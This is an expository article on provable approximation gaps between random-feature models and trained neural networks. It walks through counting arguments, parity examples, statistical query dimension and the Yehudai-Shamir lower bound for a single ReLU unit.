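# Provable gaps between random-feature models and learned-feature networks, and what they imply about leftover random weights

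## Random features, learned features and what a gap between them means

In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes a number from the input, and the network outputs a weighted sum of those numbers. Ordinary training adjusts both the hidden weights and the weights in the sum. A random-feature model has the same structure, but its designer picks the hidden weights at random, freezes them, and trains only the weights in the sum. This makes training fast and easy to analyse, and the results are respectable on many tasks. For some target functions, however, theorists have proved that a random-feature model can need a number of units exponential in the size of the input to match a single unit with trained weights. These proofs are also relevant to ordinary networks, because training starts from random weights and may leave part of them in place.

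### The two models

Let the input x be a vector with d coordinates. A two-layer network of width N computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

Here ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the input x with the i-th hidden weight vector, bᵢ is a constant offset called the bias, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A feature is the output of one hidden unit, σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ), as a function of x. The readout is the weighted sum of the features with coefficients aᵢ.

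A learned-feature network trains N readout coefficients, N biases and N weight vectors of d entries each, or N(d + 2) numbers in total. A random-feature model trains only the N readout coefficients. With d = 1,000 and N = 5,000, the learned-feature network trains 5,010,000 numbers and the random-feature model trains 5,000. At the same width, the learned-feature network can compute any function the random-feature model can, because its hidden weights and biases can take the same values. Any gap in what the two can represent therefore favors the learned-feature network.

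Error is usually measured by the squared error, the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the input distribution, where f is the model and g is the target function. Dividing this by the average of g(x)² gives the relative error. A model that always outputs zero has a relative error of 1, so 1 is the baseline.

Fitting the readout is an ordinary least-squares problem, because the features are fixed once they have been drawn and f is linear in the unknown coefficients a. Given m training examples, let Φ be the matrix whose entry in row j and column i is the value of feature i on example j, and let y be the vector of target values. The mean squared error on the examples is then ‖Φa − y‖²/m. This error is convex in a, and its minimisers are the solutions of ΦᵀΦa = Φᵀy. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, so any error that remains there comes from the features and not from the optimiser.

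The same point can be seen geometrically over the whole input distribution. The functions available to the readout form a linear subspace, the span of the N features. The best readout gives the function in that subspace nearest to the target, and the remaining square error is the squared distance between the two. Proving that random features fail means proving that this distance stays large. This picture does not apply to the learned-feature network, whose hidden weights sit inside σ and are then multiplied by the aᵢ. Its error surface is generally not a bowl, and guarantees about training are much harder to prove.

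### From the perceptron to very wide networks

Random hidden connections go back at least to *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), which described a hypothetical nervous system with a retina, a layer of "association" units and a set of responses. In its simplified form, each association unit takes signals from points scattered at random over the retina and fires when the sum of excitatory and inhibitory signals reaches a threshold. Learning changes each unit's "value", the strength of the impulse it passes on, but not the wiring. In the notation above, σ is a step function and the values correspond to the aᵢ.

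The modern revival of random features was meant to make kernel methods practical on large data sets. These methods, which dominated machine learning in the early 2000s, use a function k(x, x′), called a kernel, to score the similarity of two inputs. A kernel equals the inner product of two feature vectors, which may be infinitely long, so an algorithm that needs only inner products can use all those features without listing them. But it needs a table of scores for every pair of training examples. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), proposed approximating the kernel with inner products of short random feature vectors, then fitting a model to those features by least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. On a forest-cover data set of 522,000 examples, an exact kernel machine took 44 hours to reach an error of 2.2%. One of their two random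 constructions reached the same error in 25 minutes. The other, built from sines and cosines, still had an error of 11.6% with 5,000 random draws, an early hint that the choice of features matters.

A year later, the same pair's *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008) dropped the kernel and treated random features as a learning method in their own right. It proves a guarantee for a class of losses used in classification. Suppose the target is a weighted combination of all possible features, in which no feature has a weight larger than C times the probability density with which the random draw produces it. Then the model's expected loss exceeds the best in that class by at most an amount of order C(1/√m + 1/√N). This bound does not depend explicitly on d, but C can. If the target depends heavily on directions that the draw almost never produces, C is so large that the guarantee is useless.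 In the paper's experiments, the random-feature method needed more features than AdaBoost, which selects each feature to suit the data, to reach similar accuracy. It still ran one to three orders of magnitude faster because random features took so little computation.

Around 2018, random features also became a candidate explanation of deep learning. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, gradient descent follows a kernel that stays constant during training. Other groups proved that very wide finite networks reach low error, and *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) describes what their proofs have in common. Some of the proofs cover training only the hidden weights, with the readout fixed, and show that few ReLU units switch between on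 and off for any given input. Others cover training all the layers but stopping before the hidden weights have moved far. In both cases, the network behaves like a linear model over features fixed by its random initialization. If practical networks also learned this way, random features would explain much of their success.

The features in question are slightly richer than the ones defined so far. Write θ for all the weights of a network and θ₀ for their initial values. Close to the start,

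f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩,

where the gradient ∇f collects the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. Those derivatives, taken at θ₀ and used as fixed features, are the tangent features, and their inner product for two inputs is the tangent kernel. In the two-layer network the derivative with respect to aᵢ is just the random feature σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ). The derivative with respect to the k-th entry of wᵢ is aᵢ σ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) xₖ, with σ′ the slope of σ, and it accounts for small movements of the hidden weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits the tangent kernel along this line and notes that the second part makes it richer than a pure random-feature kernel, though the theory remains one of fixed features.

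Training is lazy when the approximation above stays accurate to the end. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives a general treatment of the phenomenon and attributes it to scale more than to width. If a smooth model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α over a fixed training time, which is too little to change the tangent features appreciably. Scaling the output this way makes almost any parametric model lazy, but it also turns the model into a linear method.

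Chizat and colleagues also tested whether good image classifiers are lazy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two wide convolutional networks scored 89.7% and 91.0% after ordinary training, while lazy versions of the same architectures scored 61.7% and 56.7%. The lazy scores were low partly because of a numerical difficulty, since those networks did not fit even their training data (61.0% and 55.0% there). A fairer comparison is with the 84.2% that other researchers had reported for random features on the same task. That leaves a practical gap of about six or seven points of accuracy, which is modest compared with the exponential gaps that theorists would later prove for specially chosen targets. The experiment is still evidence against laziness as the explanation for why networks perform well. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) still starts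 from the common view that networks succeed because their features adapt to the data, unlike the frozen features of kernels and lazy training.

### What a separation has to prove

Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2019), in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, proved that for inputs in a bounded region, random ReLU features can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy in square error, with high probability over the draw, once the number of features N is large enough. A gap between random-feature models and learned-feature networks must therefore be a gap in how large N has to be.

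A separation is a proof that one kind of model can handle a function efficiently and another kind cannot. A full separation between random and learned features has three parts. The first is a lower bound showing that, with high probability over the random draw, every readout over N features has a sizeable error unless N is very large. The second is a small network that represents the target exactly or approximately. The third is an efficient training method that finds such a network from data.

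The lower bound has to cover every readout. An experiment in which random features do badly shows only that one procedure failed with one N, and a different penalty or a longer run might have succeeded. Some theorems don't quite meet this standard because they assume that the readout coefficients are not extremely large. The assumption is mild in practice, since training rarely reaches exponentially large coefficients, but it leaves open whether a readout with larger coefficients could succeed.

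Unless a small network can fit the same function, the lower bound may have nothing to do with learning features. For example, a function's value at each of the 2ᵈ corners of a d-dimensional cube could be set by an independent coin flip. Random features cannot fit this function with any reasonable N, and neither can a trained network of reasonable size, because the function contains more information than the weights can hold.

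The training method is easy to forget. If a small network exists but no efficient procedure finds it, the theorem shows the advantage of knowing the right features, not of training. Yehudai and Shamir's target is a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs, and they rely on earlier work showing that gradient methods can learn such a unit. They acknowledge in a footnote that the earlier results usually leave out the bias term, which the target in their lower bound has. They do not expect the omission to matter, and it probably doesn't, but their lower bound and the training guarantee they cite concern slightly different units.

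Tangent features need a separate lower bound because they include more than the random features do. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) gives a two-parameter model in which one step of gradient descent brings the square error close to zero, while the model's tangent kernel at initialization does no better than predicting zero everywhere. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) gives a more recent separation.

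### A linear target

Yehudai and Shamir introduce their main theorem with a case that can be worked by hand and shows all three parts. The activation σ is the identity and there are no biases, so each unit outputs ⟨wᵢ, x⟩. The target is g(x) = ⟨v, x⟩, where v has length 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian, meaning each coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden weight vectors are drawn independently from a rotationally symmetric distribution.

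A readout over these features computes Σᵢ aᵢ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ = ⟨u, x⟩, where u = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ. Its square error is the average of ⟨u − v, x⟩², which equals ‖u − v‖² for standard Gaussian inputs. The smallest error a readout can achieve is therefore the squared distance from v to the subspace that the random vectors w₁ to w_N span.

When N is at most d, that subspace has dimension N and a uniformly random orientation. Rotation preserves distances, so we can take the subspace to be the span of the first N coordinate axes and v to be a random unit vector z. The squared distance is then the sum of the squares of the last d − N coordinates of z. All d squares add up to 1 and have equal averages, so the expected error is 1 − N/d, which is at least 1/2 for N ≤ d/2. The probability that the sum falls more than 1/4 below its average is at most exp(−cd), for some constant c > 0 independent of d. Hence, with probability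 at least 1 − exp(−cd), every readout over d/2 or fewer random directions leaves a squared error of at least 1/4. The target's mean square is 1, so the relative error is also at least 1/4.

One trained unit with w = v and a = 1 fits the target exactly. This solution is also easy to find. With a held at 1, the error as a function of w is ‖w − v‖², which has its minimum at w = v. A gradient step of size η multiplies the difference w − v by 1 − 2η, so for a small fixed step size the difference shrinks geometrically.

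In this example, the gap in width is at most a factor of d. The expected error falls steadily as N grows, from 0.5 at N = d/2 to 0.1 at N = 0.9d, and reaches zero at N = d, where the random directions span the whole space. The two models then train almost the same number of parameters, since the single unit has d trained hidden weights and the random-feature model has d trained readout coefficients. The random-feature model's inefficiency is in storing d² frozen weights. The gap can be much larger when σ is nonlinear. For a suitable ReLU unit, Yehudai and Shamir prove that either the number of random features or the size of the readout coefficients must grow exponentially with d.

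### The random part of a trained network

In the linear example the trained unit ends at v wherever it began, and nothing of its starting point survives. Larger networks need not forget their start so completely. Stack the hidden weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W. After training,

W = W₀ + ΔW,

where W₀ is the random initial matrix and ΔW is the sum of all the changes that training made. A random-feature model has ΔW = 0. In lazy training ΔW is so small that the features hardly alter. In a network that learns features, ΔW changes them substantially, yet some of W₀ may still be present in the final weights. That leftover is the random residue.

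Random-feature models need exponentially many features to reproduce even one simple trained unit. The theorems that establish this concern networks whose hidden weights are all random, with only a readout fitted on top, so they don't directly show that the random residue in a trained network of ordinary size computes little. In a trained network, each unit applies σ to the sum of a random and a learned contribution, and a nonlinear σ does not split its output into a share for each. This leaves open whether the theorems still limit how much computation the random residue can perform when training has shaped ΔW around it.

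## Why a fixed set of features cannot fit many unrelated functions

In the linear example, a random subspace of d/2 dimensions missed about half of a target that lived in d dimensions. The space of functions of a d-dimensional input is much larger and contains exponentially many mutually uncorrelated functions, but N features span at most N of its dimensions. If a family contains far more than N uncorrelated targets, no set of N features can approximate most of them well. Nearly every lower bound on random-feature models relies on this dimension count.

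### The counting argument

The inner product ⟨f, g⟩ of two functions is the average of f(x)g(x) over the input distribution. Functions φ₁ to φ_M are orthonormal if each has a mean square of 1 and any two different ones have an inner product of zero. When the target is one of these functions, the square error equals the relative error because the target's mean square is 1.

Fix any N features. The best readout projects a target φᵢ onto their span, so by Pythagoras the target's mean square of 1 splits into the mean square of the projection, which is the share of the target that the features capture, and the error that remains. Now choose orthonormal functions u₁ to uₙ that span the same space as the features, so that n ≤ N. The captured share of φᵢ is the sum over k of ⟨uₖ, φᵢ⟩². Add up the shares of all M targets and swap the order of the sums:

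Σᵢ shareᵢ = Σᵢ Σₖ ⟨uₖ, φᵢ⟩² = Σₖ Σᵢ ⟨uₖ, φᵢ⟩² ≤ Σₖ 1 = n ≤ N.

The inequality comes from reversing the roles of features and targets. For each k, the sum over i is the share of uₖ that the targets capture, which is at most 1. Dividing the inequality by M shows that N features capture an average share of at most N/M of the targets, so the average relative error is at least 1 − N/M.

The bound holds for every fixed set of features, so it also holds on average when the features are random. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, proves the bound in this form and adds that the inequality becomes an equality when the targets form a basis of the whole function space. In that case, any N linearly independent features capture an average share of exactly N/M across the targets, so better design can only move the captured share between targets without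 raising the total. For example, using N of the targets as features fits those N perfectly but captures nothing of the others.

Hsu does not know where the argument began, but he traces his version to a lemma in Barron's *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993). Barron proved that N sigmoidal units with adjustable weights can approximate any function in a certain smoothness class with a squared error of at most a constant divided by N. He then used an early form of the counting argument to show how large the error of N fixed features must be on the worst functions in such a class.

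### Parities

A clear example uses inputs whose d coordinates are each +1 or −1, with all 2ᵈ combinations equally likely. A parity is the product of a subset of the coordinates, such as x₁x₄x₉. It equals −1 when an odd number of those coordinates are −1, and +1 otherwise. Each subset defines one parity, so there are 2ᵈ parities.

Every parity squares to 1, so its mean square is 1. The product of two different parities is the parity of the coordinates that appear in only one of them, because xᵢ² = 1 cancels the coordinates they share. This product is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. All 2ᵈ parities are therefore orthonormal.

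With d = 30, there are 1,073,741,824 parities. A million features capture less than 0.1% of each parity on average, so the average relative error is above 99.9%, barely better than the 100% error of a model that always outputs zero. Reducing the average relative error to 10% would require at least 966 million features.

Most of those parities involve about half of the coordinates, but the gap is already large for parities of only three. With d = 100 there are 161,700 of these, and 10,000 features capture at most about 6.2% on average.

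A small network can compute any one of these functions exactly. Take x₁x₂x₃ and let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3. With σ the ReLU,

x₁x₂x₃ = −1 + σ(s + 3) − 2σ(s + 1) + 2σ(s − 1).

At the four possible values of s, the right-hand side is −1, 1, −1 and 1, which matches the parity. The constant comes from a unit with zero weights and a bias of 1, so four ReLU units are enough. The same construction handles a parity of k coordinates with k + 1 units, so at d = 30 no parity needs more than 31. Unlike the earlier coin-flip function, a parity is hard only for a model whose features must be fixed before the relevant coordinates are known. The construction does not show whether gradient descent can find the small network.

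How fast the gap grows depends on how many coordinates the parities involve. For fixed k, the number of k-bit parities grows roughly as dᵏ/k!, which is polynomial in d. It becomes exponential only if k grows with d. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a similar bound for functions that combine several parities of a few unknown coordinates. If the largest product in such a function has k factors, any linear method needs on the order of dᵏ training examples to do well for every choice of those coordinates.

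Unlike the counting argument, that last bound concerns examples rather than features, but in a kernel method each example supplies one feature. After seeing m examples x₁ to x_m, the method predicts with a weighted sum of the m functions K(x, xⱼ), where K is the kernel. Hsu points out that a kernel method therefore needs at least (1 − e)M examples to guarantee an expected relative error of at most e on every one of M orthonormal targets. For the parities with d = 30 and e = 10%, that is again 966 million.

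Choosing the inputs in advance does not help a kernel method, although it makes the problem trivial for other learners. If one coordinate is −1 and the rest are +1, the parity is −1 exactly when it includes that coordinate, so 30 such examples, one per coordinate, identify the parity. A kernel method given the same 30 inputs and labels has only 30 features, which capture on average less than 3 × 10⁻⁸ of each parity. Hsu notes that efficient non-kernel algorithms that choose their inputs in advance exist even when random errors corrupt some of the labels.

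### Dimension complexity

The exact dimension complexity of a class of functions is the smallest number of fixed features that lets a readout reproduce every function in the class exactly, at every input. For a finite class of real-valued functions, it equals the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of a table with one row for each function and one column for each input. The table for the parities has 2ᵈ linearly independent rows, so their dimension complexity is 2ᵈ.

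Exactness is too strict a demand for a theory of learning, since a learner is usually content with a small error. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, therefore defined an approximate version that also allows the features to be random. Fix an input distribution and a tolerated loss ε. The approximate dimension complexity is the smallest N for which there is a way of drawing N features at random such that, for every function h in the class,

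E[ min over a of loss(Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ, h) ] ≤ ε,

where f₁ to f_N are the drawn features and the expectation E is over the draw.

Exact dimension complexity can be much larger than the approximate version. Kamath and colleagues exhibit a class of 2ᵈ functions on d inputs of ±1 whose exact dimension complexity is exponential in d. Yet for any known input distribution, on the order of 1/ε² features are enough to reach loss ε, however large d is. This is possible because every function in the class agrees with some member of a short list on all but a small fraction of the inputs, and the functions on that list can serve as the features. A lower bound on exact dimension complexity is therefore weak evidence that a class is hard to learn with fixed features, and the useful lower bounds are those on the approximate version.

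The definition depends on the order in which its parts are chosen:

1. Fix the input distribution.
2. Choose a rule for drawing N features, with full knowledge of the class and of the input distribution.
3. Fix the target.
4. Draw the features.
5. Choose the best readout, with full knowledge of the target and of the features.

It matters that step 2 comes before step 3, because if the target were chosen first, a single feature equal to the target would be enough. A network that trains its hidden weights can exploit this because it adjusts its features after receiving information about the target. Step 5 favors the random-feature model by letting it use the best possible readout, with coefficients of any size, without estimating them from data.

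Swapping the first two steps gives a distribution-free version, in which one rule for drawing features must work for every input distribution. This can only raise the number of features needed, so a lower bound for a single input distribution, such as uniform ±1 inputs, also holds for the distribution-free version, but an upper bound may not.

Kamath and colleagues also prove that the approximate dimension complexity is a lower bound on the number of training examples for linear and kernel methods that limit the sum of squared coefficients. This bound does not apply to methods that penalize the sum of absolute coefficients instead. If the features are all the functions in a finite class, such a method can learn the class from as few examples as any method needs, because the penalty favors readouts that use few features. But it still needs as many features as there are functions, which for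 the parities with d = 30 means computing more than a billion features for each example.

### Nearly uncorrelated functions

Few natural classes contain as many perfectly orthogonal functions as the parities do. The statistical query dimension counts functions that are nearly orthogonal. Suppose every function in a class has a mean square of 1 under a given input distribution. The statistical query dimension of the class is then the largest t for which it contains t functions whose pairwise inner products are all at most 1/(2t) in absolute value. The name comes from the study of learning algorithms that access data only through approximate averages. The parities have a statistical query dimension of 2ᵈ under uniform ±1 inputs, but it can be smaller under other distributions. For example, if x₁ always equals +1, then x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ are the same function.

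Kamath and colleagues measure error by half the squared error, ½(f(x) − h(x))² on average. For a loss of ε on this scale, they prove that

N ≥ (1 − 4ε) × (statistical query dimension).

The proof resembles the count for orthonormal targets. Let h₁ to h_t be the nearly uncorrelated functions and f₁ to f_t their best readouts over N features. If every target has an expected loss of at most ε, some draw has an average loss of at most ε over the t targets, so we fix that draw. Since the fᵢ all lie in a space of N dimensions, there are at least t − N orthonormal coefficient vectors v for which Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ = 0. For each such v, the combined error Σᵢ vᵢ(hᵢ − fᵢ) equals Σᵢ vᵢhᵢ. Its mean square would be 1 if the hᵢ were orthogonal. The small correlations can change it by at most (Σᵢ |vᵢ|)²/(2t), which is at most 1/2, so it is at least 1/2.

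These mean squares sum to at least (t − N)/2 over the t − N vectors. That sum cannot exceed the total squared error of the t fits, which is at most 2εt. So (t − N)/2 ≤ 2εt, which rearranges to N ≥ (1 − 4ε)t.

A relative error of e corresponds to ε = e/2, so the bound becomes (1 − 2e)t and rules nothing out once e reaches 1/2. This is a weakness of the proof and does not mean the task becomes easy there. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, proved a version that stays informative for larger errors. Let κ be the square root of the sum of ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩² over all pairs with i ≠ j. Then N features capture at most a fraction N(1 + κ)/M of a target, averaged over M targets. For the t functions in the definition above, κ is below 1/2, which gives N ≥ (2/3)(1 − e)t. The bound of Kamath and colleagues is stronger for relative errors below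 1/4. At a relative error of 1/2, where their bound is zero, the newer one still requires t/3 features.

By the same formula, if typical inner products have size c, then κ is about cM and the average captured share is at most about N/M + cN. Adding targets shrinks the first term but not the second, so this method cannot prove that many more than 1/c features are needed. An exponential lower bound therefore requires exponentially small correlations between targets. None of these bounds restricts the readout coefficients, so Kamath and colleagues could use them to remove the condition on coefficient size from Yehudai and Shamir's theorem about ReLU units. The bounds all rely on squared error, and comparably strong ones are much harder to obtain for the fraction of misclassified inputs.

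### From most targets to every target

The counting argument shows that most targets in a family are hard for a given set of features, but not which ones. In the example of 10,000 features and 161,700 three-bit parities, the captured shares add up to at most 10,000, so at most 20,000 parities can have half or more of their mean square captured. The features capture less than half for each of the remaining parities, of which there are at least 141,700. But x₁x₂x₃ need not be one of them, since a designer could include it among the features. It is therefore impossible to prove that x₁x₂x₃ is hard for every fixed feature set.

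A bound for one particular target requires an assumption about how the features are drawn. Hsu and colleagues assume that reordering the coordinates of a hidden weight vector does not change its probability, which is true of most random initializations. Uniform ±1 inputs have the same property. Relabeling the coordinates can therefore turn x₁x₂x₃ into x₇x₂₀x₅₁ without changing the distribution of the inputs or the random features, so the expected captured share must be the same for both targets. By the same argument, all 161,700 three-bit parities have equal expected shares. Since these shares average at most 6.2%, 10,000 random units capture at most 6.2% of x₁x₂x₃ on average over the draw. The chance that they capture at least half of it is then at most 12.4%, because otherwise the average would exceed 6.2%.

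Hsu and colleagues apply this reasoning to inputs spread uniformly over the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, with sines of sums of coordinates in place of parities. With d = 30, one of their hard targets is sin(π(x₁ + … + x₁₅)). There are 155,117,520 ways to choose 15 coordinates out of 30, and the corresponding sines are all orthogonal to one another. By the theorem, a model needs at least a quarter of that many random ReLU units, about 38.8 million, for an even chance of reducing the relative error to 1/16.

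The bound can be weaker for a specific target, because only functions that a relabeling of the coordinates can turn into one another count toward M. Relabeling can turn a three-bit parity into other three-bit parities but never into a four-bit one. It leaves the product of all d coordinates unchanged, so M = 1 and the bound is vacuous. This is a real exception, because hidden weight vectors with all entries equal are symmetric under reordering and, with enough different biases, fit that parity using the construction given earlier.

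Rotations give a richer symmetry. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the random hidden weights form a matrix W whose distribution does not change under rotation. Let the target be a single-index function g(⟨v, x⟩), which depends on x only through its projection onto a direction v. For any rotation R, replacing x by Rᵀx leaves the input distribution unchanged, so the error of the best readout is also unchanged. The replacement turns the hidden-layer inputs Wx into WRᵀx and the target into g(⟨Rv, x⟩). Since WRᵀ has the same distribution as W, the error for v has the same distribution as the error for Rv. A rotation can carry v to any other vector of the same length, so if random features tend to fail for one v, they tend to fail for every v of that length.

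The linear example fits this pattern, with x₁ to x_d as the orthonormal targets. By rotational symmetry, every other unit direction is equally hard to fit. The features lie entirely in the span of the d targets, so for N ≤ d the count is an equality and again gives an expected error of 1 − N/d. With a suitable nonlinear g, d-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions whose targets are almost uncorrelated, so the same reasoning gives an exponential bound.

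Yehudai and Shamir state their theorem about ReLU units in two forms. The first allows features from any distribution but guarantees only that some hard weight vector exists. The second requires the features to depend on the input through a random matrix whose rows are uniform on the unit sphere, and this symmetry extends the result to every target weight vector of a given length. Even then, the proof shows only that a suitable bias for the target exists and does not give its value.

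"Every target" here means that for any target fixed before the features are drawn, most draws fail on it. It does not mean that most draws fail on every target at once, which would be false. Once the features are drawn, the model can fit any of its N random units perfectly, with a coefficient of 1 on that unit and 0 on the others. A target chosen without knowledge of the draw is very unlikely to be fit this well.

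### Depth and independence

The counting argument applies however the features are computed. If they are the outputs of the last hidden layer of a random fifty-layer network, and that layer has 10,000 units, they capture on average at most 6.2% of the three-bit parities with d = 100. This is the same bound as for a single random layer with 10,000 units, because frozen weights in earlier layers can make the features more complicated but not more numerous. The rotation argument also extends to deep networks, as Yehudai and Shamir remark, because it needs only the first layer to be random and symmetric. The later layers can compute any function of Wx.

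The same counting argument applies to tangent features, but there are more of them. A two-layer network of width 100 with 100 inputs has 10,200, one for each trained weight or bias. In lazy training, this network can capture on average at most 6.3% of the three-bit parities, although four of its units with the right weights could compute any one of them exactly.

The bounds for a named target depend on the number of features, and they also require the features to be independent of that target. Suppose a network with 10,000 hidden units is trained on x₁x₂x₃ and its hidden weights are then frozen. Its features may fit that parity perfectly, because they were learned from its labels. But across all 161,700 three-bit parities, those 10,000 features still capture at most 6.2% on average.

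## Why a single neuron can need exponentially many random features

Parities are convenient for proofs, but they are very different from what networks usually have to learn. Yehudai and Shamir used a simpler target, a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs, which a network of width 1 computes exactly. The counting argument does not work directly on such units because they are too strongly correlated. Two ReLU units with no bias and perpendicular weight vectors, each scaled to a mean square of 1, have an inner product of 1/π, about 0.32. With correlations that large, the argument gives a lower bound of only a few features. The proof instead sums many ReLUs into functions that are nearly uncorrelated.

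### The statement

The inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and the target is σ(⟨w\*, x⟩ + b\*), where σ is the ReLU. The weight vector w\* has length d³, and the bias b\* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in absolute value. (The paper's introduction gives the length as d², but its theorems use d³.) The model is a weighted sum of N features, Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ(x).

Yehudai and Shamir prove that there are positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ for which the following holds. Suppose that d is above c₁ and that no feature has a root-mean-square value above exp(c₂d). Then any readout whose square error is at most 1/50 must satisfy

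N · maxᵢ |aᵢ| ≥ exp(c₃d) / (200d⁴).

The number of features, the largest coefficient, or both must be exponential in d. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − N·exp(−c₃d) over the draw of the features. The paper gives no values for the constants, so the bound can't be calculated for a particular d.

The theorem has two forms. For features fᵢ(Wx), where the rows of the random matrix W are uniform on the unit sphere, a single bias b\* makes the target hard for every w\* of length d³. For features from an arbitrary distribution, the theorem guarantees only that the target is hard for some w\* of that length. This second form also covers kernel methods and the tangent features of a ReLU network that trains only its hidden weights.

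### A wave made of ReLUs

Let T = 6d² + 1 and define

ψ(t) = −1 + σ(t + T) + 2 Σₙ (−1)ⁿ σ(t + T − 2n), with n running from 1 to T.

At t = −T this function equals −1 and starts to rise with slope 1. Two units later, the next ReLU switches on with coefficient −2, and the slope becomes −1. After another two units, a ReLU with coefficient +2 returns the slope to 1. The result is a triangle wave between −1 and 1 with period 4, extending from −T to T. At d = 100, it requires 60,002 ReLUs and has about 30,000 periods.

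Applying the wave to a projection of the input gives ψ(⟨w, x⟩), where w has norm d. For Gaussian inputs, ⟨w, x⟩ has a standard deviation of d, so the wave extends about 6d standard deviations in each direction and covers practically every input. Yehudai and Shamir show that the mean square of ψ(⟨w, x⟩) is at least 1/6. For large d, it is close to 1/3.

Waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated. A sine wave of the same period accounts for 98.6% of the triangle wave's mean square, and for sine waves the calculation is short. If u and v both have length d, the correlation between sin(π⟨u, x⟩/2) and sin(π⟨v, x⟩/2) is, up to a negligible correction,

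exp(−π²‖u − v‖²/8) − exp(−π²‖u + v‖²/8).

At d = 100, this exceeds 1% in size only if u points within about 1.1 degrees of v or −v. Two random directions meet this condition with probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁹. The waves oscillate so fast that a slight tilt puts them out of phase on most inputs.

The proof needs a little more, namely that a wave in a random direction is nearly uncorrelated with any fixed function f, whether or not f is itself a wave. Yehudai and Shamir derive this from an earlier lemma of Shamir's on periodic functions. Averaged over all directions w of length d,

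⟨f, ψ(⟨w, ·⟩)⟩² ≤ 20 · exp(−cd) · (mean square of f),

where c is a positive constant.

Once the features are drawn, each feature is a fixed function, so its inner product with the wave is exponentially small for nearly every w. A readout's inner product with the wave is then at most N · max |aᵢ| times an exponentially small number. For any function g, the square error between g and the wave is at least the wave's mean square minus twice the inner product of g and the wave. A readout with moderate coefficients therefore has a square error of nearly 1/6 or more.

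The lower bound on the error for the wave implies one for a single ReLU. Suppose the features could fit every ReLU in the wave with a square error of at most ε. Summing those readouts with the wave's own coefficients, and using one extra constant feature for the −1, would give a readout for the wave. The absolute values of the ReLU coefficients sum to 12d² + 3, so the wave's square error would be at most (12d² + 3)²ε. The wave's error cannot be much below 1/6, so at least one of the ReLUs has a square error of roughly 1/(864d⁴) or more.

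That ReLU has a weight vector of length d and a bias between −T and T. Since σ(st) = sσ(t) for every positive s, multiplying the weights and bias by d² multiplies the output by d² and the squared error by d⁴. The scaled unit has weights of length d³, a bias of up to about 6d⁴ and a constant error. For features of the form fᵢ(Wx), rotational symmetry extends the result to every direction.

The constant should be near 1/900 rather than 1/50, because the paper's proof squares an error that is already squared. The proof also shows that some ReLU in the wave is hard for each draw of the features, but it could be a different ReLU for different draws. The argument therefore shows only that there is one bias whose ReLU is hard for at least about one draw in 6d², while the theorem claims nearly all draws. The exponential growth still holds after both corrections, as a later proof confirms.

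### Removing the limit on the coefficients

The proof needs the condition on coefficient size because it handles the features one at a time. Two features can each be nearly uncorrelated with a wave ψ even though their difference is correlated with it. For example, if f₂ = f₁ + 10⁻²⁰ψ, then a readout with coefficients of 10²⁰ on f₂ and −10²⁰ on f₁ recovers ψ exactly. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition was unnecessary.

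Kamath and colleagues proved them right by working with the whole span of the features. They drew t = exp(cd/3)/2 random directions, for some constant c > 0, and showed that with probability at least 1/2 every pair of the corresponding waves has a correlation of at most 1/(2t). The statistical query dimension of the waves is therefore exponential in d, and so is the number of features needed to fit them, whatever the coefficients. Features that fit every ReLU would also fit every wave, so the bound also applies to ReLUs.

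The resulting theorem covers ReLU units with weights of length up to order d³ and biases up to order d⁴ (14d³ and 98d⁴ in the proof). For Gaussian inputs and any tolerated loss below 1/4, the approximate dimension complexity of this class is exponential in d. Because the theorem bounds the expected error over the random draw of features, it guarantees that at least one fixed unit in the class is hard on average across draws. If the features are rotationally symmetric, the expected error depends only on the unit's weight length and bias, so units that share these values are equally hard whatever their direction.

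Shamir's lemma gives a shorter proof of the same conclusion. We can apply it to orthonormal functions that span the features, instead of to the features themselves. There are at most N of these functions, so on average over directions they capture at most 20N·exp(−cd) of a wave's mean square. In the example with f₁ and f₂, the two features can produce one wave, but they are useless for the waves in nearly all other directions.

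### How small an error of 1/50 is

With weights of length d³ and no bias, the target's mean square is d⁶/2. A square error of 1/50 is then a relative square error of 1/(25d⁶), or 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ at d = 100. The square root of that is 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the model has to match the target to about two parts in ten million. The same square error would be a loose requirement if the target's mean square were near 1.

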